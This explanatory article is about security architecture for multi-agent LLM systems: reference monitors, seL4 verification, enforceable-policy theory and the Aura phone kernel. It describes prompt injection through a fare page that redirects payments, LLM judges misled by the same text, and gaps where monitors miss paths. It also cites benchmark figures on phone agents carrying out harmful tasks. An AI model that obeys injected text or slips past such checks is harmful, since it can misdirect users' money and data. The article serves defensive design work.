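# System agents, application agents and a governing kernel: who holds authority in a multi-agent system, and whether it can be shown to be safe

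## Planning, acting and permitting: the three roles

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose and carry out actions for a user. In a multi-agent system, several such agents share the work. In one common division, a system agent takes the user's request, plans, and assigns work to application agents, each of which works inside one application or service with limited permissions. Some designs add a governing kernel, a component separate from the agents. Every consequential action must pass through the kernel, which can refuse it. The name comes from operating systems such as Windows and Linux, where the kernel is the privileged core that controls what ordinary programs may access.

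Agents now spend money, send messages and change files, and text they read can misdirect them. A governing kernel is supposed to limit the damage, but whether it does depends a good deal on which component holds which authority.

### How an agent acts, and how a web page can misdirect it

Suppose a user tells a phone, "Find the cheapest train to Lyon, pay, and put it in my calendar." A language model alone cannot do any of this, because it only maps text to probabilities for what comes next and has no side effects (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Ring-0 by Default*). Ordinary software around the model carries out the actions. The developer gives the model a list of functions, here perhaps one that searches fares, one that pays and one that adds a calendar entry. In a tool call, the model's output names a function and fills in the details (Paris to Lyon, Friday morning), and the software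 runs that function and appends the result to the model's input text. The model produces its next output from the longer text, and the loop continues until the errand ends.

The trip to Lyon takes at least three tool calls, to fetch a page of fares, move money and change the calendar. The fare page is the weak point because a stranger wrote it and the model reads it in the same stream of text as the user's request. If the page tells AI agents to send the payment somewhere else, the model may comply. In this attack, called prompt injection, an agent treats text placed in the data it reads as an instruction. Li and colleagues trace it to how agents are built. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, tool results and file contents all go to one model, which cannot tell them apart.

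### Who plans, who acts, who permits

Developers often call the central component of a multi-agent system the "orchestrator", but the word covers two jobs with rather different needs.

Planning means working out what the user wants and which steps lead there. Does "cheapest" include a 5 a.m. departure with two changes? Which Friday? A planner needs a wide view to answer, including the user's habits, the diary and whatever the other agents report. Permitting means deciding whether one particular action goes ahead, such as a payment of €39 to the railway. That takes a narrow view, and a component that never reads the fare page is harder for the fare page to mislead. Between the two lies the acting itself, inside the rail, payment and calendar services. With all the roles separate, the errand looks like this:

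| Component | What it reads | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| System agent | The request, the user's preferences, reports from other agents | Plan, assign steps, ask for permissions |
| Rail agent | Fare pages, journey details | Search fares, ask to hold a seat |
| Payment agent | The order and its price | Ask to make one payment |
| Calendar agent | The journey times | Ask to add one entry |
| Governing kernel | Each proposed action, its proposer, the permissions in force | Allow or refuse |

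Many systems do not separate these roles. The simplest arrangement gives one agent every permission, so the model reading the fare page also holds the card and the calendar. This is quick to build, and the request cannot be garbled in a handover between agents. Li and colleagues find this arrangement in widely used coding agents, which they describe as running "at ring 0", the processor mode that an operating system reserves for its kernel. Approval prompts and sandboxes (enclosures that restrict the whole program) limit the agent's authority as a whole, but everything inside the agent runs with the same privileges. An attacker who plants an instruction on the fare page could therefore misuse any permission the agent has.

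A more careful arrangement separates the application agents but keeps planning and permitting in one component. *AgentOS* (2026) proposes such a design, in which a single natural-language interface replaces separate applications. Its "Agent Kernel" interprets the user's intent, coordinates the agents, rations their use of the model and enforces security. This is safer than a single agent, because a rail agent without a card cannot pay anyone. But the rail agent reports back to the planner in text, which can include the hostile line. If the planner accepts the false instruction, it will then judge its own plan, and no other component will check it.

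With a separate kernel, the system agent can only propose actions. Suppose the user has approved one payment of at most €60, to be made to the railway today. The kernel rejects a proposal to pay anyone else, however persuasive the text behind it, because it only checks the proposal against the permission. Aura, a phone design with a system agent, application agents and a kernel, follows this pattern. The kernel does not catch every error. If the rail agent reports a €59 ticket as the cheapest when a €39 one exists, the payment meets every condition and goes through.

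Designs divide these roles in different places, which makes them hard to compare. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an architecture proposal without experimental results, separates a governance plane, which decides what should happen and under whose authority, from a coordination plane, which runs the approved work. This division doesn't match the one between permitting and planning, because the governance plane also does planning work when it captures the user's intent and looks for suitable providers. The proposal also allows the two planes to share one process, in which case separating them would do little against a hostile program in that process.

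### What a permitting component has to be

The standard requirements date from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Existing defenses kept outsiders out but were little use against what the study calls a malicious user, who has legitimate access and can write programs that subvert the system from within. An application agent is in a similar position, since it already has access to the system.

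Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor. It checks every reference that a program makes to data, to devices or to other programs against a list of what the user behind that program may do. One can write the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, resources across the top and permitted operations in the cells. Checking an action before it takes effect is mediation, and Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that performs it:

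- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker simply changes the checker.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness one can assure. Without that, nobody knows whether the other two requirements hold.

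The study applied them to a commercial system, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even when it was working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it was far too large to analyze, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several teams had already broken into it.

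A language model does badly by the same standard. Li and colleagues conclude that safety rules written into an agent's instructions satisfy none of the three requirements. An LLM judge, a language model used to decide whether an action fits the user's intent or a policy, also has difficulty meeting them. It can settle questions that no fixed rule anticipates, such as whether a €3 seat reservation belongs to "the cheapest train". But it reads text that an attacker may have influenced, and no one can analyze its billions of weights the way Anderson wanted to analyze a small program.

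*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) developed this idea into design principles that engineers still use. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires caution about reusing the results of earlier checks, because permissions can change. If the user withdraws permission to pay while the rail agent is holding a seat, a "yes" stored a minute earlier is wrong. Least privilege gives each component only the permissions its task needs. The rail agent doesn't need the calendar, so it gets no access to it, and an investigator who later finds a strange calendar entry can rule that agent out.

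Complete mediation is harder to establish than to claim. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a kernel that checks agents' calls to tools. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system were mediated. A rebuilt test then found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated, and the author withdrew the earlier claim. The measured result still supports complete mediation for tool calls and for the functions the runtime offers to agents, but six disclosed paths through system calls (a program's direct requests to the operating system) remained unchecked.

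Even a perfect monitor depends on other parts of the system. Anderson's concept assumes that the system knows who each user is, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. The trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, so it varies with the claim. For the claim "no payment goes to anyone but the railway", the base includes the kernel, the operating system beneath it, the store that holds the card details and the screen on which the user confirms. It can leave out the system agent, whose mistakes cannot break the claim. For "the user gets the cheapest train", the base must also include the system agent and the rail agent, so it can no longer be small and checkable.

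### Authority from two sources

Refusing an action is simple when the component requesting it has no right to it, but harder when the component has the right and uses it for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had a license to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler's license was valid, and the billing records were lost.

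The compiler had authority from two sources, its own license and the user's request, and no way to state which one it was using. A component that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it has since been known as a confused deputy. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capability tokens, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as unforgeable tickets. A token identifies the object and authorizes the action, and its holder can sometimes pass it on. The user would hand the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no token for the billing file could not direct the compiler to that file.

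A payment agent with general access to a card is the same kind of deputy. A token that allows only one payment to the railway, of up to €60, removes most of the opportunity for confusion. When one agent delegates to another, the scope it passes on should never exceed its own, which Sharma and Shah make a rule.

Agents have a weakness that Hardy's compiler lacked. The compiler's code kept the user's file name separate from its own, so it needed only a way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each file. A language model mixes text from the two sources before it chooses an action, so a misled system agent may request a token made out to the wrong payee. Some designs therefore give data a provenance label (also called a taint label), which records where the data came from and stays on anything derived from them. A kernel can then refuse any payee whose name came from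 a web page, even when the system agent makes the request.

### What would show that such a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the phone, the claim might be that no payment leaves the account without the user's approval. The argument would be that every payment passes through the kernel, the kernel accepts only valid tokens, only the user's confirmation creates a token, and no agent can alter the kernel. Each step needs its own evidence, perhaps a count of the paths a payment can take for the first and a proof about the kernel's code for the second.

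Anderson's certification procedure comes close to this. It requires a proof that a model of the system is secure, then a demonstration that the built system corresponds to the model. The study gave much less weight to hired attackers, then called "tiger teams". A successful break-in reveals a flaw, but a failed one doesn't show whether the system is secure. The same is true of experiments in which an agent system withstands a fixed set of attacks.

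### Where the operating-system comparison came from

*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) treats the language model as the kernel and agents as the applications running on it. This kernel interprets the user's request, breaks it into subtasks and selects tools, none of which an ordinary kernel does. Security was not the main concern when researchers began to compare agents with operating systems, and this early comparison gave planning to the component that, in an operating system, grants permissions.

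AIOS, which followed in March 2024, moved the kernel out of the model. Mei, Li and colleagues (2024) start from an errand much like the one to Lyon, in which a travel agent books flights, pays and updates a calendar, and ask how multiple agents like this can share one model. Their kernel is a layer of software that queues requests, pauses and resumes the model's work, and manages memory, storage and tools. In a later version, Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report agents running up to 2.1 times faster. In one test, scheduling cut the total running time from 152 minutes to 74, largely because requests no longer overflowed the graphics processor's memory, which had forced them to start again.

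AIOS also has an access manager, which decides which agents may read one another's data and asks the user to confirm irreversible operations such as deletions. The experiments measure speed, consistency and task success but include no hostile agents, and the first version left protection against attacks to future work. Unlike a scheduler, which can assume that programs will use the interface it offers, a reference monitor has to assume that some will try to bypass it. Li and colleagues see the same gap across the field: agents acquired the functions of an operating system on the assumption that the model cooperates, whereas operating systems developed their protections on the assumption that a running program may be hostile.

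More recent work has begun to use "kernel" in Anderson's sense. *AgentKernel* (2026) defines it as a reference monitor that all incoming content, outgoing actions and messages between agents must pass through. The kernel also holds the agent's private key, confirms the agent's identity to other agents and hosts plug-in security modules. Each of these services adds code to the kernel, which has to be small enough to verify.

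## What operating-system kernels can guarantee

Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyze completely. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) were the first to achieve this for a general-purpose kernel. In *seL4*, they proved that the code of the kernel of the same name behaves exactly as its specification requires. In the late 1970s, a team working on UCLA Secure Unix had finished a fifth of its proofs after five person-years, and had to simplify the kernel in ways that made it about ten times slower. A governing kernel for agents is unlikely to do better than seL4, so the limits of seL4's guarantee probably apply to it too.

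### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept as little code as possible in the processor's privileged mode. The kernel manages memory, schedules programs, passes messages between them and checks their permissions. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel comes to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

The proof links three descriptions of this kernel. An abstract specification states what each operation does but not how. For scheduling, it lets the kernel pick any program that is ready to run, or none. A more detailed, executable specification fixes the choice by priority, taking programs of equal priority in turn, and includes the queues that make the choice fast. The team rewrote this second specification by hand in C for speed. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification,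 which in turn refines the abstract one, so every step the C code can take matches a step the abstract specification permits. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that mechanically checks each inference in a proof.

The proof assumes that a program running on the kernel may change anything it has access to, in any way, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs as well as well-behaved ones. No sequence of requests, however malformed, can crash the kernel, send it into an endless loop or make it depart from its specification. This makes a proved kernel attractive for agents, because nobody has to predict what the language model will do.

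The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Of the 20, 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods. The proof runs to 200,000 lines. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the main work of verifying it began, and the verification found 144 more. Most were typos and similar slips, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

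### What the proof takes for granted

The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware, cache management and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. By 2014 Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, had added a proof that the kernel's binary code matches the C, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. They also proved that the kernel protects integrity by enforcing access control (a program cannot change what it has no permission to change) and protects confidentiality by controlling the flow of information. *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the archive page of the Trustworthy Systems research group, also lists system initialization among the later additions.

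A kernel's guarantees still assume that the hardware works correctly. In *Microkernel Mechanisms for Improving the Trustworthiness of Commodity Hardware*, Shen and Elphinstone point out that cosmic rays and alpha particles cause transient faults in ordinary machines, which may break the isolation between programs even when the kernel's code is correct.

Configuration probably matters more for agents. The *seL4 whitepaper* limits the security proofs to a correctly configured system. If whoever sets up the phone gives the rail agent access to the card, the kernel will enforce that configuration.

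The specification can also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the code and uses simpler concepts, and that the proof excludes whole classes of error. This is a good reply for a specification of memory pages and queues, but it would be weaker for one of what a traveler wants from a booking agent, which is hard to write in any notation.

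### Preventing the wrong action, ensuring the right one

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the kernel approach could ensure properties other than security. He concluded that a kernel can rigorously exclude certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not, but cannot exclude faults of omission, in which it fails to do something it should. This is because a kernel influences the programs above it by withholding operations. For example, if two programs can communicate only through the kernel, it can prevent them from communicating by providing no channel, but it cannot make either program send the right message by withholding an operation.

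Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, restates the argument as two conditions and applies them to a real standard for traffic lights. The kernel must control every variable in the safety rule, and nothing outside the kernel may be able to break the rule. In symbols, the requirement is `∀α ∈ op*: P(α)`, where `P` is the rule and `op*` is the set of all sequences of operations, inside or outside the kernel.

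One of Ammann's rules is that when two directions of traffic conflict, at least one of them has a red light. A kernel that sets the lights can reject any command that would break this rule, even if the rest of the controller, whose source code can exceed 10 megabytes, is full of faults. But enforcing the rule doesn't make the controller useful, because keeping every light red would satisfy it while stopping all traffic.

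The kernel's position also determines which rules it can enforce. Traffic lights have a hardware unit outside the controller that forces them into a safe state when it detects conflicting signals. This unit catches a short circuit that turns on two green lights, which a kernel inside the controller would miss because the commands were correct. But the unit applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds everywhere. If a traffic engineer has specified six seconds between one green light and a conflicting one, the unit accepts a change after five seconds, whereas a kernel inside the controller has the engineer's figures and can reject it. Ammann recommends having both. Agent systems face a similar choice. A check at the network connection covers every program on the phone but can't easily tell a payment from a seat reservation, while a check close to the agents can tell them apart more easily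 but doesn't cover every program.

### The limit on monitors that watch and halt

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved a more general result that also applies to monitors outside kernels. The monitors he considers, such as reference monitors and firewalls, observe a program's steps one at a time and halt the program when its next step would violate the policy. They have no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

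Let `p(σ)` mean that the monitor accepts `σ`, a sequence of steps that makes up one run of the program. Any policy that the monitor can enforce then has to meet three conditions:

- It must judge each run separately. A system satisfies the policy exactly when `p(σ)` holds for every run `σ` that the system can produce.
- Violations must be final. If `p(τ)` is false for a finite run `τ`, it is false for every continuation of `τ`. The program might stop right after `τ`, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
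- Violations must appear in finite time. If `p(σ)` is false, some finite beginning of `σ` already fails.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties in the technical sense: they require that some definite "bad thing" never happens. "No payment goes to anyone but the railway" is one. Requirements that something good eventually happens are liveness properties, which these monitors cannot enforce. Schneider's example is a guarantee that a customer who has paid receives the service. However long the customer has waited, the service may still come, so a violation is never certain. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

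Adding a deadline makes guaranteed service a safety property. If service is due within 60 seconds, a violation is definite once that time has passed without it. But the monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after it halts a program.

Confidentiality in the strict sense fails the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a medical letter and then sends a hotel the word "yes". Whether this reveals anything about the letter depends on whether the agent would have sent "no" if the letter had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. seL4's information-flow proof is consistent with this because a proof considers all possible runs in advance. A monitor has to enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks but also blocks some harmless runs.

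### One rule as a state machine

"No message to an outside address after reading a private file" is a rule of this stricter kind. It adapts Schneider's example of a rule that forbids all sending after a file has been read. The monitor needs two states, open and restricted, and starts in the open state. Reading a private file moves it to restricted, and any other action leaves it open. In the restricted state, it accepts every action except sending a message to an outside address.

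Suppose the agent arranging the trip to Lyon attempts five actions:

| Step | Proposed action | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the public timetable | Open | Allow | Open |
| 2 | Email the hotel (outside address) | Open | Allow | Open |
| 3 | Read the user's medical letter (private file) | Open | Allow | Restricted |
| 4 | Email a colleague (inside address) | Restricted | Allow | Restricted |
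| 5 | Email the hotel again | Restricted | Refuse | Restricted |

Schneider's monitor would halt the agent at step 5. The monitor in the table blocks the action and lets the agent continue, though Schneider sees no real difference between the two. Steps 2 and 5 are the same kind of action, but the monitor treats them differently because it has stored one bit of history. It doesn't need to interpret the message or the agent's reasons for sending it. A hostile web page might lead the agent to try to send the letter to a stranger, but the monitor would still block it.

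The rule can be too strict, since the message at step 5 might contain only an arrival time. It can also be too lax, since the colleague who receives the email at step 4 may have an agent whose own monitor is still in the open state and would let it forward the text outside. To prevent that, the designer needs either one monitor for both agents or a provenance label that stays with the text.

Defining the actions takes work too. Schneider warns that the rule has its intended meaning only if its definition of sending covers every way to send, even those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent can also pass text to outsiders through a calendar invitation, a shared document or a request to a website. The unchecked system calls in *Governed MCP* were omissions of this kind.

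The user might also want the errand to produce an accurate summary and a purchase that matches what they wanted. The kernel can't check accuracy itself, even though accuracy resembles a safety property in that delivering a false summary is a bad thing that happens at a definite moment. Schneider's monitors also need a test that they can compute for each action, and the kernel receives only a request to deliver some text. Whether that text agrees with its source depends on what both of them mean, which no variable under the kernel's control records. An LLM judge could estimate the agreement, but the guarantee would then be no better than the judge. Even a perfect test could only block bad summaries and couldn't produce a good one.

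The user's wishes are even harder to enforce. Suppose two users' agents search the same fares, choose the same train and make the same payment, but one user wanted that train and the other wanted a later one. Because the two sequences of actions are identical, no test on the sequence can accept one purchase and reject the other. A designer can make part of the wish observable by asking the user to confirm. "No purchase unless the user has confirmed the payee and the price" is a safety property, and a small state machine can enforce it. But, as with the €59 ticket, the user may confirm without knowing that a cheaper ticket exists.

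### Monitors that edit the sequence of actions

Besides halting a program, some monitors can suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action that the program never requested. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, call a monitor with both powers an edit automaton. In their example, a program takes apples from a market and has to pay for them. If it takes apples before paying, the automaton holds that action back. If the right payment comes next, the automaton releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and aborts the transaction. A monitor for the train errand could treat a reservation and its payment the same way, or insert a cancellation if the agent reserves a seat and then stops.

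Whether this gets around Schneider's limit depends on the definition of enforcement. Bauer and colleagues' strict definition requires the monitor to pass each action of an acceptable run as it arrives. Under this definition, edit automata can enforce only safety properties if the program can produce any sequence of actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) drop the timing requirement. They require soundness, meaning the output always obeys the policy, and transparency, meaning the monitor preserves the effect of any run that already obeys it.

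Under this looser definition, a monitor can hold actions back and release them once the sequence has become acceptable. It can enforce essentially every safety property, some liveness properties and some policies that are neither. Roughly, any endless run the policy accepts must keep reaching points where everything so far is acceptable, so that the monitor can release the actions it has held.

In practice, a monitor can't delay some actions without stopping the agent's task. For example, an agent needs the fare page before it can choose a train. Bauer and colleagues add that a monitor may be unable to suppress output that goes straight to a device, or to insert a signature without the private key. Someone must also specify in advance which action to insert. That is easy for canceling an unpaid reservation, but no comparable rule identifies the train the user would have preferred.

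### Authority that travels with tokens

In the systems described so far, one central mechanism applies a policy to every action. Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) criticized kernels that impose a single policy on a whole system. His example was a print spooler, the program that queues users' files for a printer. Under the usual military rule, a program could read files only at or below its own security level and write only at or above it. The spooler had to run at the highest level to read everyone's files, so the rule prevented it from deleting the less secret ones after printing. It needed an exemption, which made it another program that the system's security depended on. Rushby proposed treating a secure system as a set of separate machines with known connections. The kernel would only keep the machines separate, and components would enforce whatever policies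 they needed.

Object-capability systems also distribute authority. A program can act on an object only if it holds a capability token for that object, which it gets either by creating the object or from a program that already has a token. In the Lyon errand, the system agent would pass the token for the railway payment to the payment agent, and the payment would go through because the token is genuine, without a central policy-maker judging it at the time.

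seL4 itself uses capability tokens, so a small kernel and distributed authority are compatible. The kernel records which tokens derive from which others, and can find and cancel all the descendants of a token before anyone reuses the memory it refers to. Even free memory comes in the form of tokens. Authorized programs decide how to divide it up, and the kernel checks that the pieces don't overlap. Klein and colleagues therefore had to prove only that the mechanism works, and not that the programs' decisions are sensible. The combination is an old one. Neumann and Feiertag (2003), in *PSOS Revisited*, look back on a formally specified system with capability tokens whose design began in 1973, although that project never completed substantial proofs about its code.

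Distributed authority is harder to audit, because finding out who can pay means tracing where the tokens may have gone instead of reading a central list. A plain token also can't enforce a rule that depends on history, since a token for the outbox remains valid after the agent has read the medical letter. The designer can solve this by giving the outbox token only to a small program that runs the two-state machine, and having the agents send their mail through it. The kernel then ensures that agents have no other route to the outbox, and the program applies the rule. As Klein and colleagues note about memory allocation, moving a policy out of the kernel does not remove it from the trusted computing base. But engineers can verify the program separately, relying on what they have already proved about the kernel, and some recent monitors for AI agents come with proofs.

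Changing a proved kernel takes a lot of work, even when the change is small. After finishing the first stage of the proof, seL4's designers added a token that lets a program answer one request and disappears after use. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort, because the change broke assumptions about how tokens are created and removed. Developers who keep adding services to an agent kernel would have to repeat this kind of work or give up the proof.

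## A phone design with a system agent, application agents and a kernel: Aura

*Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) proposed Aura, a phone design from Tsinghua University, as an alternative to assistants that operate a phone through its screen. Aura's single kernel applies fixed rules where it can, for example to check a payment, and uses a language model for questions those rules cannot settle, such as whether the user wanted a particular train.

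Such an assistant takes screenshots and taps buttons, so while it books a ticket, its screenshots also capture any private message that pops up. The paper's main example is Doubao Mobile Assistant, a commercial ByteDance product with very broad permissions. In Aura, apps offer agents structured interfaces instead. The rail app returns its fares as a list, so no agent has to read them off the screen.

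### What each part may do

The system agent turns the user's request into a plan, chooses an application agent for each step and tracks its progress. It has special privileges from the phone's manufacturer but cannot operate third-party apps. Application agents operate those apps, each in its own sandbox and with only the details its step requires. Some are passive tools, such as a calculator or a booking interface, while others run their own language model and can work through several steps within their app.

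The Agent Kernel mediates all messages between the system agent, the application agents and outside services. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that ordinary software cannot read or change. When the phone starts, each piece of start-up software checks the signature of the next before running it. If the kernel or its configuration fails this check, the kernel does not load and the phone offers no agent functions. These measures address Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. His requirement that it be small is harder to meet, because this kernel also filters text, labels memory, evaluates intentions and keeps an audit log.

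Planning and acting are not fully separate either. Zou and colleagues note that the system agent, like the application agents, must call Android's own functions to change anything on the phone. A misled system agent could therefore attempt some harmful actions itself, and only the kernel's checks would stop it.

### The train ticket's path through the kernel

Consider the errand to Lyon again. Before it begins, the rail agent needs an identity. When the user installs the rail app, the kernel has the protected hardware generate a pair of keys for the app's agent. A Global Agent Registry, which operating-system vendors and phone makers would run, then signs an identity card:

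`C_agent = Sign_GAR(DID_agent ∥ K_pub ∥ S_max)`

Here `DID_agent` identifies the combination of developer, app and user, and `K_pub` is the agent's public key. `S_max` is the permission ceiling, which lists every kind of permission the agent may request and every internet domain it may contact. The registry can reject an excessive ceiling, such as one that would let a calculator request camera access. When the system agent calls the rail agent, the kernel verifies their cards and issues session tokens. A token works only in the process that received it, so another app cannot use a stolen one.

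The kernel also filters what goes into the system agent's model. It uses fixed patterns to find card numbers and similar data in the user's request, and a small recognition model on the phone to find less regular data, such as home addresses. If it finds any such data, it prompts the user to choose whether to send the text, redact it or stop. It rejects requests that contain blacklisted phrases, and for sensitive matters such as payments it can use a cloud model to check for hidden malicious intent.

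The list of fares arrives with the rail agent's signature. The signature proves which agent sent the list, but the prices may still be wrong or the text may contain a hostile instruction. The kernel therefore wraps the list in markers. The system agent's model has standing instructions to treat everything between these markers as data and never as a command, and the kernel can add a reminder at the end.

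Everything in the agents' memory carries a provenance label. The user's input and the system agent's internal state count as verified. Anything from web pages, third-party apps or the clipboard counts as tainted, and so does anything an agent derives from it. If a high-impact call would use a tainted item, the kernel stops the call and shows the user a confirmation card. Only the user's physical approval removes the tainted label. In the errand to Lyon, the price comes from the rail agent, so the payment would always need confirmation. This is strong protection if the user reads the card carefully, but the same question would come up at practically every purchase.

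Before each step, the system agent's model works out the smallest set of permissions the step needs, `P_req`. The kernel then checks that every requested permission lies within the ceiling (`P_req ⊆ S_max`). If the rail agent's ceiling does not include the user's contacts, the kernel immediately refuses a request for them. If a permission lies within the ceiling but the agent does not yet hold it, the kernel prompts the user.

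The kernel keeps a list of high-impact calls, including payments, changes to stored data, access to contacts or location, software installation and messages to outside servers. When an agent makes one of these calls, the kernel suspends the agent and checks the provenance labels. If the call would send data out, the kernel also compares the destination with the domains on the agent's identity card. If the destination is not on the card, the kernel drops the request and alerts the user.

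Calls that pass these checks go to an LLM judge, the Runtime Alignment Validator. It reads the user's original request, the history of the task and the proposed action. It can allow the action or hold it until the user confirms. For example, it allows a phone call after the request "Call Mom" but holds risky or ambiguous actions.

Several of these checks combine a fixed rule with a judgment that the rule takes as given:

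| Check | Settled by a fixed rule | Left to a model or the user |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the signature is valid and the token belongs to this process | Nothing |
| Input filtering | Whether the text matches known patterns or blacklisted phrases | Whether other text is private or malicious, and whether the planner obeys the markers |
| Provenance | Whether tainted data would enter a high-impact call | Whether to approve it |
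| Permissions | Whether the request lies within `S_max` | Which permissions the step needs |
| Network | Whether the domain is on the list | Nothing |
| Fit with the request | Nothing | Whether the action serves the user's purpose |

### Fixed rules that rely on a model's answer

The markers around the fares are the weakest of these protections. The kernel can reliably insert them, but it cannot make the model follow the rule about them. That rule is an instruction in a prompt, and such instructions meet none of Anderson's requirements. Zou and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the markers ensure hostile text in an app's reply cannot alter what the system agent does. The markers may make successful injections rarer, but the later checks have to contain the damage from any that succeed.

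The permission check is a fixed rule, but both of the sets it compares can be too broad. `S_max` is set at registration and has to cover everything the agent might ever do. It lists kinds of permission and domains but not amounts or payees, so if it includes payments, it allows €600 as well as €60. `P_req` should be much narrower, but it comes from the system agent's model, which may already have read the hostile page. If the page has misled the model, `P_req` can include more than the step needs, and the kernel has no independent record of those needs to check it against. A capability token for one payment of at most €60 to the railway would be stricter than either set.

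Before turning a plan into calls, the system agent also checks its own plan for "semantic drift", such as a ticket purchase that gradually becomes the installation of a new app. This may catch accidental mistakes, but a planner that has accepted a false instruction can't reliably check its own plan. The same problem arises in *AgentOS*.

Provenance labels are hard to apply to a language model's output because any of it can depend on everything in the input. After the system agent has read the fares, a cautious rule would mark all its later output as tainted, and the user would have to confirm nearly everything. A more lenient rule would require a way to tell which parts of the input the model used. Aura requires derived data to inherit the label, but the design includes no method for deciding what counts as derived.

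The judge is in a better position than the planner because it answers only one question. But it also reads the history of the errand, which includes text from the rail agent. Li and colleagues found a similar exposure in tests of widely used coding agents, where a model-based permission monitor received text that the monitored agent controlled. An attacker who can mislead the planner may be able to mislead the judge with the same text, particularly if both use the same model.

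### Acting first, and content the kernel cannot see

Having a judge check every high-impact call takes time, so Zou and colleagues propose an optional mode that runs some calls first and audits them later. Once the judge has approved one call of a certain type, such as reading contacts, the kernel issues a "trust token" for the rest of the session. It lets later calls of that type through immediately while the judge checks them in the background. If the judge rejects one, the kernel cancels the token and alerts the user.

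The action comes before the check, so this is not mediation. It also relies on the result of an earlier check, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. An agent that reads the contacts a second time may do little harm if it cannot send them anywhere. But if the first call was an email to the hotel and the second sends the user's medical letter to a stranger, the alert arrives after the letter has gone. A safer version of this mode would exclude payments, messages and deletions. The design also has a "performance mode", which skips the slower checks for interactions that the manufacturer or administrator considers low-risk, so Aura's guarantees vary with its settings.

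Isolation creates a different problem, which Zou and colleagues call "contextual blindness". Neither the kernel nor the system agent reads the raw content inside an app's sandbox, so the instruction "post a comment" looks harmless to both, even if the comment would endorse hate speech. Reading more of that content would help the kernel judge such instructions, but would also make it easier to mislead.

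Aura leaves this judgment to the application agents. Under its developer guidelines, a financial agent should apply strict fixed rules to transfers, a social media agent should use a small local model to filter content, and any agent should refer doubtful cases back to the system agent. The registry can revoke the identity card of an agent that exceeds its declared permissions or gets around the kernel. But an agent whose careless developer wrote a poor filter may do neither, and the kernel cannot inspect the filter. The kernel also would not detect it if the rail agent falsely presented the €59 ticket as the cheapest.

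The guidelines also forbid application agents from opening their own network connections to bypass the kernel. This ban would be unnecessary if the sandbox made such connections impossible, so complete mediation in Aura may depend partly on developers following it.

### What the benchmark measured

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) uses 250 tasks on emulated Android phones to measure how useful and how safe phone agents are. Some tasks share an instruction and differ only in what is on the phone. In one pair, the user asks the agent to share an image over Bluetooth. The image is harmless in the low-risk version and shows credit card details in the high-risk version. A good agent completes the low-risk task and refuses the high-risk one. Asking the user for consent also counts as a refusal.

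Zou and colleagues selected 80 of these tasks, 35 low-risk and 45 high-risk. Ten of the high-risk tasks contain prompt injections. The other 35 involve unethical requests, offensive content, bias or private information. They compared Aura with two versions of Doubao, the standard one and a "Pro" version that reasons more extensively:

| System | Low-risk tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Average time per low-risk task |
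|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Standard | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | About 441 seconds |
| Doubao-Pro | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | About 513 seconds |
| Aura | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | About 69 seconds |

(The paper's introduction puts Doubao's rate of harmful actions at over 50%, which does not match these figures.)

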